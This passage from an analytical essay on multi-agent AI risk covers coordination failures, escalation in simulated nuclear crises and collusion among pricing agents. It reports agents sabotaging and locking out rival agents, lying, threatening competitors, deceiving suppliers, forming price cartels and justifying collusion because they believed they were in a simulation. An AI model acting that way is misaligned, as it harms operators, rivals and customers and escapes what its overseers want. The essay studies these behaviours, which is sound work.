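The answer depends partly on how one measures the gap. With the shared budget, working as a team lowered Opus 5's score by 34 percentage points and Sonnet 5's by only 20. Opus 5 lost more points because its coordinator's score was higher, but its teams kept 47% of that score, while Sonnet 5 teams kept 38% of theirs.

Even so, how well a model does alone is a poor predictor of how well it does in a team. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best coordinator of the five models in the clinic with scattered facts, scoring 92.6%, but its teams scored only 56.9%, the largest drop among the five. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found that larger open models did not consistently coordinate better than smaller ones. Language-model teams earned only about 6% of the available reward at easy, medium and hard difficulty.

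Teams with a clear structure seem to do better. Anthropic found that agents with assigned roles in a simulated consultancy and software company reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, both alone and in teams where a lead agent assigned the work. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and their scores differed significantly from a single agent's in only one of four comparisons. The teams were poor value for money, but their performance didn't collapse as it did among equals in CooperBench.

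CooperBench used models from 2025, so its 25% figure is probably out of date. Newer models are better at avoiding clashes and at recognising that a private fact matters. They still seem weak at working closely as equals and acting sensibly when no convention exists. Since better instructions sometimes closed the whole gap, these weaknesses look more like missing habits than limits on capability. Khatua and colleagues got only marginal gains from better prompts, but they too think training could solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues may therefore be right in the long run, provided that developers train for coordination instead of waiting for it to appear.

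### From software teams to roads and power grids

Most of this evidence comes from software and office work, where a failure usually wastes a few hours. There are reasons to expect coordination to be either better or worse in traffic, electricity supply or emergency response.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls software an exception among the areas where agents work, because errors surface quickly and programs can check the results. Programmers can also undo a bad change. If agents fail to coordinate even in software, they may do worse in areas such as driving, where nobody can test a decision before acting on it or undo a collision.

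Emergencies also leave less time to coordinate. The agents in CooperBench could exchange messages throughout their work and still failed, so taking the messages away would be unlikely to help. Acting before reading a message, as the agents did when they ordered a meal before seeing a friend's request, could be much more serious in an emergency control room. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* found that agents coped better with handovers, in which one agent starts a job and another finishes it a little later, than with other kinds of coordination. An ambulance crew handing a patient to a hospital has some time between the two steps, but two power companies that must cut demand at the same moment have almost none.

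Some systems must act faster than a language model can respond, so they may have to run programs written in advance. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write such programs, and the programs seemed to rely on arbitrary conventions even more than agents that chose each move as they went. Many programs matched signals to animals by alphabetical order. This can work if both programs start from an English description, but it can fail if one starts from a German description, because dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*) in German.

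On the other hand, drivers have traffic law and grid operators have technical standards and rehearsed procedures, so they don't have to improvise with strangers. The models in the driving experiment seldom failed before their special training, presumably because they already behaved alike. A common rule could make agents from different companies behave alike too. Practice also helped in *CoopReflect* (2025), where language models that were weak by today's standards drove simulated cars. They coordinated badly at first, even when they could talk, but crashed much less after learning from their attempts.

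The results from software therefore have little bearing on routine traffic or ordinary grid operation, where coordination relies mostly on rules. They are more relevant to rare emergencies that no rule covers, in which agents from several organisations have only seconds to act. Suppose a storm cuts off part of a region's power supply, and several companies' agents must decide immediately whose customers to disconnect. The agents all want to save the grid, but they could still fail by choosing incompatible plans. Each company would also prefer that another company's customers lose power, and better communication alone won't remove that disagreement.

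## Do AI agents escalate conflicts that their users would rather avoid?

Better communication can't solve the problem facing the power companies' agents in a storm, because each company would rather another company's customers lose electricity than its own. But conflicting interests alone don't explain why the agents would fight. Fights waste resources, and two sides that can foresee the likely result could avoid that waste by agreeing on something similar in advance. Political scientists have long asked why states fail to do this, and their answers apply to software agents too.

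### Why rational rivals fight at a loss

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would still fight when they take all the losses from war into account. He set aside irrational leaders and those who leave the losses to others.

Suppose two sides contest a prize worth 100. If they fight, each loses 20 in the fighting and has an even chance of winning the whole prize. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30. The first side could get anything from 31 to 69.

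More generally, if the first side would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides a and b, both prefer any split that gives the first side between 100p − a and 100p + b. The stronger side gets a better deal, but its strength is no reason for a war. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so more destructive fights leave more room for agreement. (This assumes that the sides can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling.)

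Now suppose each side thinks it would win three times in four. Each values fighting at 75 − 20 = 55 and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 110, more than the 100 the prize is worth, so no split works. If each side were less overconfident and put its chances at 65%, each would demand 45, and they could still make a deal.

The two sides can't both be right, and Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. They must therefore know different things. One reason they don't just tell each other is that both gain by seeming stronger than they are, so neither can take the other's word. Another is that revealing a strength can destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how good the Japanese army had become. If Japan had announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe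 it, and explaining the plan for winning might have ruined the plan. Russia thought Japan would not dare to attack and refused to compromise.

AI agents may be better than generals at estimating the odds of winning a war, but that alone would not stop disagreements about those odds from causing wars. Even perfect forecasters can disagree if each has seen only its own side's secret information.

### Threats that carry themselves out

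Two sides that agree on all the facts can also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. The prospect of future dealings can keep two companies honest, but it doesn't help here because the victim of a betrayal may not be alive to punish it.

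With the earlier numbers, suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth 55, so each side will attack unless a peaceful split gives it at least that much. Together they need 110, which is again more than there is to divide, although this time neither side is mistaken. Fearon doubts that striking first is often such an advantage. He thinks a first-strike advantage more commonly narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other disagreements harder to settle.

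A shift in power can have a similar effect. A country may attack a rival that is growing stronger because the rival cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later. A country might attack for the same reason if it expected a rival's AI to give that rival a lasting military advantage.

Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. But the sides can often pay compensation or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done for construction contracts. Powell (2006) treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem. Drawing lots avoids a fight only if the loser accepts the result.

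One way to protect a peace is to make attacking less attractive. If an automatic system would retaliate and reduce the attacker's payoff by another 60, a surprise attack would be worth 75 − 80 = −5, and any split would be better for the attacker. A human commander might not carry out the same threat, since retaliation can't undo the attack, and an enemy might gamble on that hesitation. An automatic system removes that doubt. People call such a system a "dead hand", after the nickname of a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

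That lack of control is also dangerous, because nobody can stop the system from retaliating after a false alarm. Suppose two countries each have a dead hand with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is nearly 10%. If one system launched by mistake, the other would retaliate against a real attack. A commander who responds more slowly is a weaker deterrent but has some time to find out what happened.

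Software also makes smaller commitments easy to make. A buyer could publish its agent's instruction never to pay more than $90, hoping to force the price down, while a seller publishes an instruction never to accept less than $110. Both would have been happy with $100, but now neither agent can agree to it.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's experiment with incompatible orders is a good test of how agents behave when they can't all succeed. Three copies of one model, working on the same server, each had to rewrite the same software in a different language. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times with each model, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

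The suspicion and sabotage described earlier appeared with every model tested. Some agents wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

The endings varied much more. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either never settled or ended by force, usually because one agent shut the others out. Some runs with various models ended when all but one agent gave up. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing on a resolution.

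The agents reached a truce only after realising that the others had different orders rather than hostile intentions. They then often apologised, removed their malicious programs and asked a person to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers dropped their own versions. Like drawing lots, a contest can settle a dispute over something that can't be divided, but one agent looked for measures that would appear neutral while favouring its own language.

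In Fearon's terms, these fights were mostly due to missing information, which was easy to share because the agents had no reason to hide their orders. They also had no rival owners who might object to a concession. A company would probably replace an agent that gave away a contract after losing a friendly contest, so we should expect fewer truces when the agents work for competitors.

The 98% figure also reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents first settled the matter by force and then reversed what they had done. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action faster. A truce would help much less after a first strike in a war than after an account lockout, which an administrator can undo.

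### Was the sabotage conflict or misalignment?

No user asked for the sabotage. Christiano's test counts a system as misaligned if it does things it can easily tell its operators would not want, and the sabotage meets that test. The agents could tell that their operators would not want it. One considered cutting off the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". Another later admitted that it had behaved badly.

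But misalignment doesn't explain why the agents fought. Any one of them, working alone, would presumably have rewritten the software without attacking anybody. Even if all three had used only legitimate means, they could still have followed their instructions by reinstalling their own versions every time another agent replaced them, which would have made the server useless. The agent that was concerned about the others foresaw this risk of an "infinite deploy war". Such a war would be close to a pure case of conflict between controlled agents.

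The incompatible orders seem to have caused the conflict, and misalignment seems to have made it more underhanded. Training agents never to sabotage one another would have stopped the malicious programs, but someone would still have had to decide which language to use.

The way developers train agents may make both problems worse. Anderson expects that agents trained more aggressively to finish their tasks will become overeager, so that small mistakes in their instructions cause surprising conflicts. Training agents to withstand hostile agents can also go wrong. After Anthropic introduced such training, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed both this training and training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. But developers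 can't simply train agents to be gentle, because a real business owner wouldn't want an agent that any competitor could exploit.

### Early experiments with lakes and imaginary states

The experiments that first drew attention to these problems used models that are now very old. In GovSim, the simulation of shared lakes and pastures described at the beginning, Piatti and colleagues found that agents did better when they could talk, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The weaker models often failed to work out the long-term effects of their choices, a fault that greater capability should fix. Newer models still run into trouble when they can't talk to each other, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a computer system with requests.

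Also in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries. As Stanford HAI describes the set-up, the agents could send private messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model summarised the consequences each day. The simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

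### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions secretly and at the same time, and the actions didn't have to match the announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

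In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, which has caused some confusion. The table shows how often each model reached each level and how a deadline changed its results.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear war | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
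|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game it played against another model. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, sometimes against opponents that had learned to predict restraint. A safety test without a deadline could therefore miss how the model behaves when it is about to lose.

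Both of Fearon's problems appeared. The models had a reason to mislead each other and did so. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher stakes it usually went further than it had announced. The models also acted to protect their reputations. In one game against itself, Claude recognised that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral, then escalated sharply so that other rivals would not think it gave in to pressure.

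Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of those that involved tactical nuclear use or worse. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even a minimal one. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all actions.

These results sound worse than they are, because the rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne says that territory stands for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A compromise can save little in such a contest, whereas Fearon's two sides save 40 between them by not fighting. Restraint still had some value, because nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces and the two sides could destroy each other. But the games mainly tested how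 hard the models would fight to win, and were a poor test of whether the models would miss a deal that both sides wanted.

The simulated accidents also could only escalate the conflict. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more aggressive. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level, and the game ended before it could explain the mistake.

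The post is right that these two wars are little evidence of GPT-5.2's willingness to destroy the world, but they illustrate how small the margin for error becomes near the top of the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 described one of its strikes as "strictly limited", and a single accident turned that strike into the catastrophe the model was trying to avoid.

### How often do models recommend nuclear weapons?

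Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so AI systems are more likely to advise on such decisions than to make them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers in 151 situations, half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Varying the country and the wording, and putting every question to each model five times, produced about 380,000 answers.

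In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Gemini was the most likely to recommend nuclear use, but also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all, which it did in 58% of its answers.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from what each study counts. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and from opponents that also escalate. Jensen and colleagues' models answered single questions, so they never had to respond to a rival's last move.

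The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in at least one answer and something milder in another, so a general who wanted support for a nuclear threat might only have to ask again.

The models' advice also depended on the country. They recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

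The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move in a contest over an imaginary resource. The earlier moves were fixed, and only the model's side had nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two governments could therefore test the same model in different languages and reach opposite conclusions about how cautious it is.

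### Could AI advisers calm a crisis?

AI advisers could plausibly make wars less likely. If over-optimism causes wars, an adviser that estimated the odds well could prevent some of them. If two sides contesting the prize of 100 each put their chances at 75%, lowering both estimates to 65% would be enough to make a deal possible again. An AI adviser also has no career to protect, and it could search through far more possible deals than a diplomat could.

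Some experiments support this view. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), an earlier study by Payne, models chose the most dangerous option only once in over 700 decisions about international disputes. They tended to negotiate when they stood to gain and to match the other side's actions when they stood to lose. Payne concluded at the time that the warnings drawn from Rivera and colleagues' work were too simple. Even in the later nuclear games, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns of a crisis over an alliance without using a nuclear weapon.

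Jensen and colleagues found another hopeful sign when they repeated some questions with a "none of the above" option. In questions about arms control, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. This willingness to bargain had not shown up when models could only choose to cooperate or refuse.

The LessWrong post suggests that nuclear treaties could one day include an AI system, run by a third party, that could veto escalation but never start it. A country with such a veto might look weak, however. GPT-5.2's restraint gave its opponents the confidence to escalate, and they won. A treaty could reduce this problem by giving both sides the same veto, just as both rival boards would gain if neither agent pressed its advantage. But each government would have to trust that the other couldn't secretly switch its veto off.

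Good forecasting may not be enough either. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated. An adviser that is usually calm and right could even be dangerous if it leads people to stop checking its advice, because they could then miss a rare mistake.

### From simulated crises to real commanders

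Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between AI models as war games in the usual sense. Armies and researchers use war games to study human judgement, and they ask the players afterwards why they acted as they did. A game without people provides evidence about the models but little about how commanders would behave.

Models may escalate because of the texts they learn from. Classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts may therefore mistake the exaggeration for actual policy. If this explanation is right, better training material could make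 models less aggressive, and their present behaviour isn't an inevitable result of intelligence.

Direct comparisons with people would be more informative, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Those models are long out of date, and the experts weren't risking real lives either.

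Payne suggests that fear may partly explain the difference. Kennedy and Khrushchev were intensely afraid of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while a model can discuss it as one more move. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, but this may be partly luck. If one of those crises had gone differently, people might not seem so much more careful than machines.

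Human commanders might ignore aggressive advice from an AI, or they might defer to it, as operators of Patriot systems tended to do in Iraq. Stanford HAI cites a 2021 study which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. That could be because automation made players more aggressive, or because designers tended to automate games that were already more likely to turn nuclear. A better experiment would put people in command on both sides, randomly give some of them an AI adviser, and test whether those with an adviser found deals that the others missed.

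## Is collusion between AI agents a catastrophic risk or an economic one?

AI agents that are good at finding deals might prevent a war between two hostile governments, but they might also make deals at other people's expense. For example, the pricing programs of two rival petrol stations could settle on keeping prices high for drivers. Economists have studied this kind of collusion for longer than miscoordination or conflict among AI agents, and it has probably already cost real customers money. How it could cause a catastrophe is less clear.

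### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose three firms sell the same product, and each unit costs them 10 to make. In every round, 100 buyers each want one unit and buy from the cheapest firm, as long as it charges no more than 20. If the firms compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to 10 and nobody earns much. If they all charge 20, they earn 10 on each of the 100 units and share a profit of 1,000, or about 333 each.

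Any of the firms could charge 19.99 instead, win all the buyers and earn about 1,000 in that round. But if the other two responded by selling at 10 from then on, the undercutting firm would earn nothing afterwards, so its choice depends on how much it cares about later profits.

Let *d* be the value of a profit in the next round, as a share of the same profit now. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one round later and 81 if it comes two rounds later. For each firm, sharing the market forever is then worth:

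333 × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = 333 / (1 − *d*)

A firm that undercuts the others earns 1,000 once. Sharing is at least as good if 333 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 1,000, so *d* must be at least two thirds. With *n* firms, each one's share is 1,000 / *n* and the condition becomes *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Eight firms would earn 125 each by sharing, so *d* would have to be at least seven eighths.

Economists call this tacit collusion because the firms never have to promise one another anything. Each only has to expect its rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price. The two boards in the earlier payoff example could also escape their trap through repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation. Cooperation helped everyone in that example, but here it helps the firms and costs the buyers 1,000 a round.

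These thresholds are easy to reach. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit next year is worth about 95% of the same profit today, so even eight firms that set prices once a year could collude. For programs that change prices every hour, *d* is practically 1.

Collusion is harder to sustain when firms are slow to notice a price cut. If the other two firms took ten rounds to notice, the firm that undercut them would earn 1,000 in each of those rounds, and the threshold for *d* would rise from 67% to about 96%. Software that constantly monitors public prices removes most of that delay.

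However, the condition only shows that high prices can last once firms reach them. If every firm expects the others to sell at 10, selling at 10 is also stable. The firms still have to arrive at the same high price without discussing it, and many people long doubted that simple programs could do this.

### Programs that learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested pricing programs that use Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a score for every price it could charge in each situation. It usually picks the price with the best score and occasionally tries another. The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than firms would under competition. They also learned to punish price cuts with a period of low prices before gradually returning to cooperation.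 This punishment is milder than the endless price war in the example, but it deters undercutting for the same reason.

The result held when the sellers had different costs, when there were more of them and when demand was uncertain. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years. (A company could train its program in a simulation first, though its real rivals might then behave differently from the simulated ones.)

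Researchers also disagree about whether the programs were really colluding. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes several later studies in which similar prices came from programs that had experimented too little. A program that has hardly tried low prices may never learn that they are profitable. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, in particular whether it also learns from what it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

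Customers pay the same under either explanation, but the two lead to opposite predictions about more capable software. It should compete harder if high prices come from poor experimentation, and collude more reliably if they come from a well-founded fear of retaliation.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market is the study of German petrol stations mentioned at the beginning. No public record showed which stations had adopted pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

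Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only for stations with competitors nearby. In two-station markets, margins rose 28% if both stations adopted the software and did not change if only one did.

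The pattern suggests that the higher margins came from how the programs reacted to each other. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, a station without competitors should have gained too, and so should a station whose only competitor didn't use it. The pattern doesn't prove that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, and there is no direct evidence that the companies involved did anything illegal.

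Fast software can also raise prices without the kind of retaliation Calvano and colleagues found. Lee cites Brown and MacKay, who showed that all sellers' prices can rise when only some can change prices quickly. If one shop changes its prices weekly and its rival changes them hourly, the slower shop has little reason to offer a discount because it knows its rival will match it almost at once. This explanation doesn't fit the two-station markets, where it made no difference when only one station adopted the software, but it may matter elsewhere.

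### Do language models collude as well?

Language models don't need thousands of rounds to learn, because their training text already covers competition and price wars. Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 agents as the two sellers in the market Calvano and colleagues had used, for 300 rounds. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. According to Lee's summary, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, though small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above.

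The agents' written plans often included concerns about starting a price war. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues inserted it into agents' plans. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents then charged significantly more, while reasoning about undercutting was associated with lower prices. This experiment is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's explanation of its behaviour can be wrong. In another test, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *COLOSSEUM* that agents often wrote plans to collude but did not act on them.

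Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each of which paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

Even when Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching alone would not prove it, since competition also pushes sellers with the same costs towards the same price. The test is how far above 10 the matched prices were, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

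In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of patience more directly, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to maximise profit over a long period and others to care only about the near future. Two patient agents charged about 22% above the competitive price, and two impatient agents charged roughly the competitive price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one charged about 10% above the competitive price. This is what we would expect from the condition for *d*, which the agents had not been told about.

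The number of sellers also mattered. The middle column of the table below gives the condition from the simple example, and the last column gives the results for patient agents in the experiment, which used a different market.

| Sellers | Smallest *d* that allows collusion in the example | Price above the competitive level in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22% |
| 3 | 67% | 36% |
| 4 | 75% | 11% |
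| 5 | 80% | 3% |

The high figure for three sellers may partly reflect how Keppo and colleagues measured it. An extra seller lowers the competitive price, so the same high price is further above the competitive level. Collusion among three sellers also took longer to develop, and among five it never became stable.

But four sellers were enough for strong collusion in Lee's experiment, which used the cheapest models from four companies and kept their reasoning to a minimum. In markets with four copies of one model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted so high that too many buyers left.

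Lee's buyers had favourite brands, so undercutting was less tempting than in the simple example. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit by about 70%, whereas a fourth firm in the simple example could quadruple its profit for a round. Real products usually differ at least a little, so the simple example probably overstates how hard it is to collude.

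### Cartels among vending machines

In these experiments, the agents could do little except choose a price. Agents have more freedom in Vending-Bench Arena, the business simulation mentioned earlier, where they run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can negotiate with suppliers and email one another. Andon Labs, the testing company that runs the simulation, found that several Claude models, beginning with Opus 4.6, formed price cartels.

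As described earlier, Anthropic blamed such behaviour on some of Opus 4.7's training and left that training out of Opus 4.8. The new model still fixed prices, though less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so Anderson's claim that the cartels then disappeared isn't quite right. In one case, the model accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against sellers that undercut the agreed price.

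The change also reduced the model's earnings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model ended its simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. A shop owner would notice that difference sooner than they would notice that the model wasn't colluding. Opus 4.8 was also easier for others to cheat and negotiated less well.

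Results for later models were mixed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, some of that difference may be luck. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

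Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Neither rival colluded either, and one of them, GPT-6 Sol, won three of the four games. So a model can do well in business without joining cartels, though all three models deceived their suppliers.

The cartels often broke down. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which the agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Like the firm that charges 19.99 in the example, it gave up one cent per bottle for the chance to take everyone's customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs.

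These agents may behave differently in a real shop. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation and used this to justify colluding. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty in the game rather than to protect customers. A model that reasons like this might be more careful with a real business, where the penalties are real, or it might still collude and only be more careful about what it writes down.

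### A pure case, but a small one

Tacit collusion between pricing programs is one of the best real examples of harm that arises purely from the interaction between AI agents. Each program earns a good profit, as its owner asked. The owners needn't intend any harm, and a program can't collude alone. A cartel that agents arrange by email is a less pure case. Such agreements are illegal in most countries, so either the owner wanted one and was misusing the agent, or the agent went beyond its instructions.

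But higher prices are mostly a transfer from buyers to sellers. In the example with three firms, all 100 buyers still get the product, and the firms gain exactly what the buyers lose. In reality, some people will also go without the product, which is a loss to everyone. The effects can usually be reversed. Governments can fine the sellers or tax their profits, and a new firm can enter the market and charge less, unless joining the collusion pays better.

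If AI agents set every price in a country and all charged 22% more, as the pairs of patient agents did, the same wages would buy about 18% less. That would be a severe shock for people who live on their wages, comparable to a deep recession. It would still fall well short of the threshold for catastrophe set out earlier, because most of the money would remain in the country and a government could redistribute it.

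Collusion can even be useful. Companies that collude usually sell less than competing companies would, because scarcity keeps prices up. If the two companies on the lake formed a cartel, they would probably catch fewer fish and charge more for them, and the fish might survive. Critch's automated companies destroy the things people need because they compete too hard, so a cartel among them might slow the destruction. Whether collusion is dangerous therefore depends on who is outside the agreement and what they stand to lose.

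### Financial markets and essential goods

Collusion might cause more serious harm through financial markets. Dou and colleagues (2025), whom Keppo and colleagues cite, simulated trading programs that had private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to hold back instead of competing to use that information. This kept their profits high but made the market price a poorer guide to the asset's real value.

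Banks and pension funds rely on those prices to decide whom to lend to and what to buy. The longer a bad asset stays overpriced, the more of them will own it when its true value becomes known. Collusion could therefore make a market crash worse, but it is unlikely to cause one on its own. Colluding traders want steady profits, and a crash would usually hurt them too.

Collusion over essential goods seems more dangerous. Suppose the agents of several large grain traders each hold back a little of their stock because each has learned that the others do the same. If they sell 10% less grain and the price rises by 30%, their revenue rises by 17%. A family that spends 70% of its income on food would need 91% to buy the same meals. People have starved in past famines because they could not afford food that was for sale, so this kind of collusion could kill many people.

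For collusion over food to become a catastrophe, the colluding agents would need to control much of the supply, and other farmers and traders would have to be unable to replace what the agents held back. Governments have often released reserves, capped prices or seized stocks in shortages, and they would have to fail to do so this time. The agents' owners would also read about the hunger in the news. If they let their agents continue, it would be hard to deny that they intended the harm, or were at least reckless.

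### Can collusion concentrate power?

Profits from collusion could also give a few companies lasting power over everyone else. Sellers can collude by dividing up a market as well as by fixing prices. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents for two companies sold the same two products. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

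This can be efficient, since each product comes from the company that makes it at the lowest cost. But it leaves buyers with only one seller for each product. If agents divided up electricity, food distribution and computing in the same way, a country might depend on a single supplier for each. Its government would find it difficult to threaten those suppliers with fines or new competitors. The suppliers could use their profits to weaken competition law, which would help keep the arrangement in place. That would meet the part of the threshold about damage that takes decades to repair.

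The early steps in this story could be a pure case, because agents might divide markets without anyone planning it. It is less clear that the later steps could be, because they require turning market power into political power. If the owners do this deliberately, it is a kind of abuse that companies committed long before AI. If the agents do it on their own initiative, it is a loss of control. Alternatively, each company's agents might lobby for slightly weaker rules, which their owners would probably approve of, while nobody looks at the combined effect. This would still be a pure case, but it would happen slowly, giving voters, courts and rival industries many chances to object.

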